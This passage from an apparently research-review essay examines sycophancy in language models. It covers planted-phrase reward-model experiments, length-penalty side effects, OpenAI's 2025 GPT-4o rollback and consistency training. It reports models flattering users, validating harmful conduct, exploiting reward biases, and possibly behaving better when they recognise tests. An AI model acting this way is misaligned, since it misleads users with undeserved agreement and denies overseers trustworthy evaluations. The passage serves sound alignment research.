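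### Four studies that planted a phrase

Several other research groups report methods that reduce sycophancy along with length or other biases. If they are right, the argument from past fixes is much stronger than the results of Fein and colleagues suggest, but this depends on what each study counts as sycophancy.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues planted the sentence "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred responses, then tried to counter its effect with their method, which evens out scores between groups of responses. They trained policies and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 responses contained the sentence for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model and 19.8% with the better version of theirs.

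That measure can exaggerate the improvement. A policy that used the sentence in 95% of its responses would produce it 50 times in a row on only 8% of prompts. If the rate were the same on every prompt, a fall from 92.7% to 19.8% would mean that the share of responses containing the sentence fell only from 99.8% to 96.8%. Rates surely vary between prompts, so the real drop may have been larger, but the published percentages do not show how large. The users in this experiment were also always right.

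Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called DIR in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. During training, a small classifier learns to identify which of two responses has the unwanted feature from the reward model's activations, while the reward model learns to make the classifier fail. To test DIR, they added the same sentence telling users they were right to responses to general requests, even when the user hadn't made a claim. In the most heavily altered data, they added it to 80% of the pairs, and in 70% of those to the preferred response. A standard reward model trained on these data chose correctly in 86.4% of ordinary test pairs, but in only 79.7% when the worse response began with the sentence. DIR scored 87.2% and 86.2% on the same tests, so the sentence had almost no effect on its accuracy.

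*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, which divides a reward model's activations into a part that determines the score and a part that should carry no information about the score. Developers don't have to name the unwanted feature in advance. The test used a planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", which appeared in 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. On test data that also contained the phrase, average accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than without the planted data for CausalRM, and 11.4 points lower for a standard reward model. But the phrase doesn't express agreement with the user, since it would fit equally well before a correction of the user's mistake.

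The experiment closest to real sycophancy is in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025). Its method, CARD, also separates the activations into two parts, but uses a label for the unwanted feature. Half of the design resembles the other experiments, with "Yes, you are right." placed before 80% of the preferred answers to users who had suggested the correct answer. In the other half, users suggested a wrong answer, and the sentence came before 20% of the rejected answers. A reward model could therefore learn that the sentence usually marks a good response, and then overrate responses that contain it when the user is wrong. CARD resisted the planted sentence best. As the researchers varied how often the sentence accompanied a correct answer, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues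 and 47% for a standard reward model. Random guessing scored 49%.

| Method | What stood for sycophancy | Was the user ever wrong? | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rewards (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | "Yes, you are right." | No | Shorter responses ranked higher |
| DIR (Li and colleagues) | "Yes, you are right." | Not part of the design | Correlation with reward fell from 0.533 to 0.468 |
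| CausalRM (*Factored Causal Representation Learning*) | "Sure, here is the response:" | Not part of the design | Scores nearly constant across lengths |
| CARD (Ng and colleagues) | "Yes, you are right." | Yes | No test of length |

In all four studies, a text search could find the feature that the researchers removed, so it is a surface exploit by the definitions used here. The results are good evidence that developers can stop a reward model from overvaluing stock phrases. They provide little evidence about whether developers can stop it from overvaluing a response that adopts the user's mistake in its own words.

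Causal rewards, DIR and CARD can work with any label, not just the ones tested, so a developer could mark each response by whether it endorses a false claim. But writing those labels requires knowing which claims are false, and a developer who knows that could correct the preferences directly. If the label recorded only whether a response agreed with the user, the reward model would learn to ignore agreement. This would do harm if the reward model had been relying on users' views to identify correct answers, but not if it could identify them without that help.

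Ng and colleagues also ask when a method could find the unwanted features without labels, by comparing annotators. If every annotator responds to the relevant features and no irrelevant feature influences all of them, then the features that influence every annotator are the relevant ones. They prove that this approach works under further assumptions, including that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the underlying features. But the method couldn't distinguish an irrelevant feature that influences every annotator from a relevant one.

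If every annotator overrated long answers, comparing annotators would not reveal it, just as it would not reveal a false belief they all held. The remedies differ because a developer can label responses by length without knowing anything about their subject, but must find out that a shared belief is false before labelling it as an error.

### Length penalties with side effects

Length bias has also been harder to fix than the argument from past fixes implies. DIR had the lowest correlation between length and reward of the methods in its comparison, yet reduced it by only about an eighth. DIR worked far better on formatting. A standard reward model that Li and colleagues trained to prefer bold text and lists did so 89.0% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% of an unbiased model. The formatting bias came from planted examples in which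 formatting was the only difference between the responses, whereas longer answers often do contain more of what people want.

Li and colleagues also tried the plain formula from the start of this section, deducting 0.001 points per token, which hurt one policy but not another. The first policy's average accuracy over nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% before training to 61.4% afterwards, and its score on school mathematics fell from 83.9% to 76.0%. The second policy's average rose from 55.7% to 56.5%.

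*Reward Bias Substitution*, which has three authors in common with the study by Fein and colleagues, describes a more worrying side effect. The researchers trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. Between no penalty and the largest one, these averages changed:

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
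|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage, not the training in general.

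A plausible reason is that expressions of doubt add tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so deleting it reduces the length penalty by 0.36 points at the lower rate and 0.72 at the higher one. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model already gave lower scores to hedged answers, so removing hedges increased the policy's reward in two ways. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which might also come from leaving out useful reasoning.

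The length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to users. Such a penalty could still favor agreement in some settings, because siding with someone takes less explanation than disagreeing. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

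*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out such side effects. The proof describes four starting policies, all trained with the same repaired reward model. Training improves the first without side effects, improves the second but strengthens a different bias, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. Every score on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of each response. This is possible because the test responses were collected beforehand, whereas training leads each policy toward new responses of its own.

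The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias without strengthening another. Five reported a loss of real quality in at least one setting or showed one when the researchers retested them. These included the edit by Fein and colleagues, although it improved results for four of the five reward models in that test. The researchers recommend training policies with the corrected reward, or using it to select responses, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together to check whether a method has only replaced one bias with another.

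## What reductions of sycophancy in released models show

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that newer models are much less sycophantic than the ones they replaced. These declines are the best evidence for the argument from past fixes, because they come from deployed products rather than experiments with a planted phrase. However, the best-documented episode began with an increase in sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

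On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 the company had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

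OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small calculation shows how an extra signal can tip the balance. Suppose that the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points above agreement with a mistaken user, while users' ratings score agreement 1 point above a correction. If the ratings have weight $w$ in the total reward and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the lead for agreement is

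$$w - 0.5(1-w) = 1.5w - 0.5,$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds one third. For a policy that starts out agreeing 40% of the time, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers agreement to 31% if $w = 0.2$ and raises it to 52% if $w = 0.5$.

The episode fits the conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own prompts. It is not a clean test, because OpenAI changed the model's use of memory and its training data in the same update. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help when people later regret advice they enjoyed, but not when they never find out it was bad.

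OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy for two reasons. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared the bias of the new reward signal. Users liked the model, and a larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

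OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in its offline evaluations but had not yet made that part of its release process, so this gap supports only the claim that sycophancy is harder to fix at present. The failure of the A/B tests is closer to an inherent limit, because approval ratings alone cannot distinguish deserved approval from undeserved approval. Even so, OpenAI recognized the behavior within days once it looked beyond those ratings.

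### Figures for later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This is a commercial use of the kind of reward-side penalty that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyzed.

GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better) on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out a bad response. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the most recent GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before, so withdrawing it does not fully explain the decline.

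The measurement on real traffic is especially valuable because nobody constructed the conversations to contain an opinion. They presumably included stated beliefs, implied ones and some that users never revealed, but OpenAI does not report separate results for each, either here or for the fixed messages. The scorer may also miss some sycophantic replies. If it missed a quarter of GPT-4o's, and replies of the kind it missed were just as common in GPT-5, a measured decline of 69% would correspond to a real decline of 52%, which would still be a large improvement.

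Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, a term that suggests the model is sometimes too discouraging. The outside tests discussed earlier show that users' beliefs still influence the newest models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 agreed more often when the user implied a preference by adding "maybe?" than when the question was neutral, though the increase was smaller than the average across Parikh's 106 models. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, where users stated their beliefs, a model that always answered correctly would have adopted half of the suggestions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted far more than half and Opus 5 far fewer, so Opus 5's lower rate is not necessarily better.

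Recent models also often recognize tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its alignment evaluations. A low sycophancy score may therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

### Training a model to answer as if the user had no opinion

A reward-side penalty requires a judgment about each answer. Consistency training avoids this by using the model's own behavior as the standard. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) add a user's opinion to a question $x$ to make a second prompt $x'$. For example, $x$ might ask for the sum of 2 and 2, and $x'$ might add that the user likes the answer 5. They then train the model to respond to $x'$ as it would to $x$.

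One version of the method works on outputs. The researchers record the starting model's answer $y^*$ to the plain question, then fine-tune the model to give the same answer when the opinion is present, by minimizing

$$-\log \pi(y^* \mid x'), \qquad y^* \sim \pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The other version works on internal activations. If $h_{t,l}$ is the vector of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, the researchers minimize

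$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{t,l}(x') - h^{\text{start}}_{t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

averaging over the tokens at the end of the prompt that the two versions share. The model then processes the question much as it would have done without the opinion.

Before training a model this way, the researchers tested whether the method could work. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, a prompt containing a user's opinion and replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the opinion. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised it only to 65%, so the opinion's influence was not confined to one layer.

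For the main experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions from three sets and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also tried direct preference optimization, with the answer to the plain prompt as the chosen response and the answer to the prompt with the opinion as the rejected one. The percentages of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion were:

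| Model | Before | Consistent outputs | Consistent activations | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

After training for consistent outputs, the share of wrong suggestions that the models accepted fell by 23% to 36%, and accuracy on questions without an opinion changed by less than two percentage points. Preference optimization worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more sycophantic, even though it used the same two kinds of answer. The source of the target answers also mattered. Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the researchers trained it on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written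 for the same purpose.

Consistency training teaches the model to give the answer it would have given if the user had not stated a belief, so unlike the agreement penalty, it does not require anyone to check whether the user is wrong. This weakens the claim that belief exploits are inherently harder to penalize, at least for stated beliefs.

One weakness of the method, which Irpan and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt. The method cannot remove an error that the model makes there. A model that repeats a medical myth to a neutral user would learn to repeat it to everyone, and would then pass a swap test perfectly.

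The experiment also did not measure how much useful deference the models lost. In the training data, the user always preferred a wrong answer, so a model could have done well by learning to avoid whatever the user suggested. The sycophancy test also used wrong suggestions, and the accuracy test used none, so neither would show whether a model had started to reject good advice. The researchers warn that their models might learn to ignore too much.

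### Reversing or removing the user's assumption

Two other methods also work by changing the user's stated opinion, but they do so when the model answers. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), which introduced the swapped presuppositions described earlier, asks the model to consider what its answer would be if the prompt had suggested the opposite. The model in effect runs a swap test on itself, without being told which assumption is true. Across six models, this brought the paper's measure of sycophancy close to zero, whether the user sounded tentative or committed. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired.

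Bhalla and Gligorić also report that their method did not suppress responses to genuine evidence. If that holds more widely, the method has an important advantage over cruder ones. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed weights that supported agreement with users, their models also became less likely to accept reliable corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers.

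In research published on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute, models turned the user's statement into a question before answering it. For example, "I'm convinced that this herb cures colds" would become "Does this herb cure colds?" The researchers had found that models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and that the user's certainty and first-person wording both increased sycophancy. Turning the statement into a question removes all three influences, and it reduced sycophancy more than instructing the models to avoid it.

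Success of this kind is different from success in reducing flattering phrases. Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, uses replies that open with "excellent question" to introduce a research team's work on curbing sycophancy. Suppressing such openings would be progress against a surface exploit.

### Evidence that the habit is shallow

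The declines can be interpreted as evidence that sycophancy is a shallow artifact. On this view, the model still has a good answer available, but the user's opinion displaces it. That would explain why a short round of fine-tuning or a rephrased question helps, and why overwriting the activations had such a large effect on Gemma 2 2B. None of these methods teaches the model new facts about the subject. Training a model to write less does not require new facts either, so the comparison with length looks reasonable here.

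Yang and colleagues found that the models they studied were already sycophantic before preference training, which seems to count against this view. They conclude that developers who want to prevent sycophancy should begin with the data for pre-training and for training on example conversations. But their finding is about prevention, and a behavior that begins early can still be easy to suppress later. OpenAI attributes GPT-5's improvement to changes in post-training.

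Keeping sycophancy from coming back may be harder than reducing it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, acquired the sycophancy of whichever model had written the chosen responses, even when the data had nothing to do with agreement. Filtering with a data attribution method, which tries to trace a behavior to the training examples responsible, failed to remove the effect. Training on examples selected to maximize sycophancy raised it hardly more than training on a random selection.

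This suggests that the influence is spread thinly over the whole dataset. A developer who wants shorter answers can discard the longest chosen responses, but there may be no particular responses to discard for sycophancy. The developer would instead need to choose a less sycophantic model to write the responses, which requires only a good test of that model. The result therefore implies that sycophancy is harder to remove from data, but it does not show that a developer could not detect its return.

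### Evidence that success depends on visible beliefs

A more cautious reading is that developers have reduced sycophancy only where a swap test exists. Consistency training needs a prompt with the user's opinion and one without it. Reversing an assumption or turning a statement into a question works only if the prompt contains an assumption or a statement. None of these methods can be applied when the user's belief is unstated.

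GPT-5 is a counterexample to the strict form of this reading, because OpenAI scored individual replies without needing a second version of each conversation. A weaker form still holds, because the scorer had to recognize sycophancy from the transcript, and training could therefore reduce only the kinds that leave some sign there.

In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes, "I think I did something wrong…", and the model replies that they did nothing wrong and that their actions make sense. The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but tells them what they probably hoped to hear. A test that counted agreement with stated beliefs would wrongly record this as resistance to the user. Removing the opinion from the prompt would not help much, because the user's account of events may still invite sympathy.

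Cheng points out that personal questions like these have no agreed answer, so a single reply is hard to assess. Averages are easier to assess because researchers can compare models with people. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o answered no, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins. Even the least sycophantic model in that study validated users far more often than people did. Stanford University (2026) adds that models often affirmed users who described harmful or illegal behavior. Comparing models' replies with human ones can detect sycophancy without a swap test, but any bias the human repliers share will affect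 the result.

Information about the user can make sycophancy worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) compared models with and without such context, using two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. A stored profile of the user raised overly affirmative responses by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also reflected users' viewpoints more, but only when they could accurately infer those viewpoints from the context. Tests with short prompts may therefore understate sycophancy in products that store information about their users. OpenAI said that memory had worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

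Part of this increase has nothing to do with beliefs, since synthetic context unrelated to the user also raised affirmative responses by 15% in Llama 4 Scout. To reduce the rest, a developer could in principle use consistency training to teach the model to answer as if the profile were absent. But the profile may also include details that a good answer should take into account, such as that the user is vegetarian or has a heart condition. A developer can usually treat a user's opinion about a fact as irrelevant, but someone has to decide which parts of a profile should influence which answers.

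There is also evidence that sycophancy has not declined across released models in general. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study in which Stanford researchers selected 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users.

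This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because sycophancy can rise across twenty models while one company's newer model improves on its predecessor. But it makes those figures a weaker basis for predicting what other developers will achieve. The retest also counts against the broad claim that belief exploits resist repair, because the newest models almost never invent citations, which can also be belief exploits. However, developers can look up a citation, and they have no comparable record of what each user hopes to hear.
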